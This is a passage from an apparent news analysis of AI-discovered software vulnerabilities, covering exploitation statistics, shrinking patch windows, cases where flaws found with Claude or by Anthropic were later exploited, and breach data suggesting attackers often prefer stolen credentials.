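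VulnCheck's count appears to be the latest of its kind. Google has since said, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that AI-found flaws are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. Such flaws are especially useful to attackers, but this measures what attackers could do with them, not how often they have done it.

The broader figures are also mixed. Published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. Yet the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Vendors and users who take months to install patches therefore have less time, even if most flaws are never attacked.

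Finding and reporting a flaw first does not always protect users. The researcher Naveen Sunkavally credited Claude with 80% of the work in finding a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs, but attackers later exploited it. Attackers also exploited a flaw that Anthropic had found in Ghost, a publishing system. It was the only one of 126 published Glasswing flaws that VulnCheck could link to an attack.

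Attackers may also have little need for new flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 22% with abused login details. If a stolen password costs less than building a reliable exploit, cheaper discovery won't change an attacker's choice until exploits also become cheaper to build.
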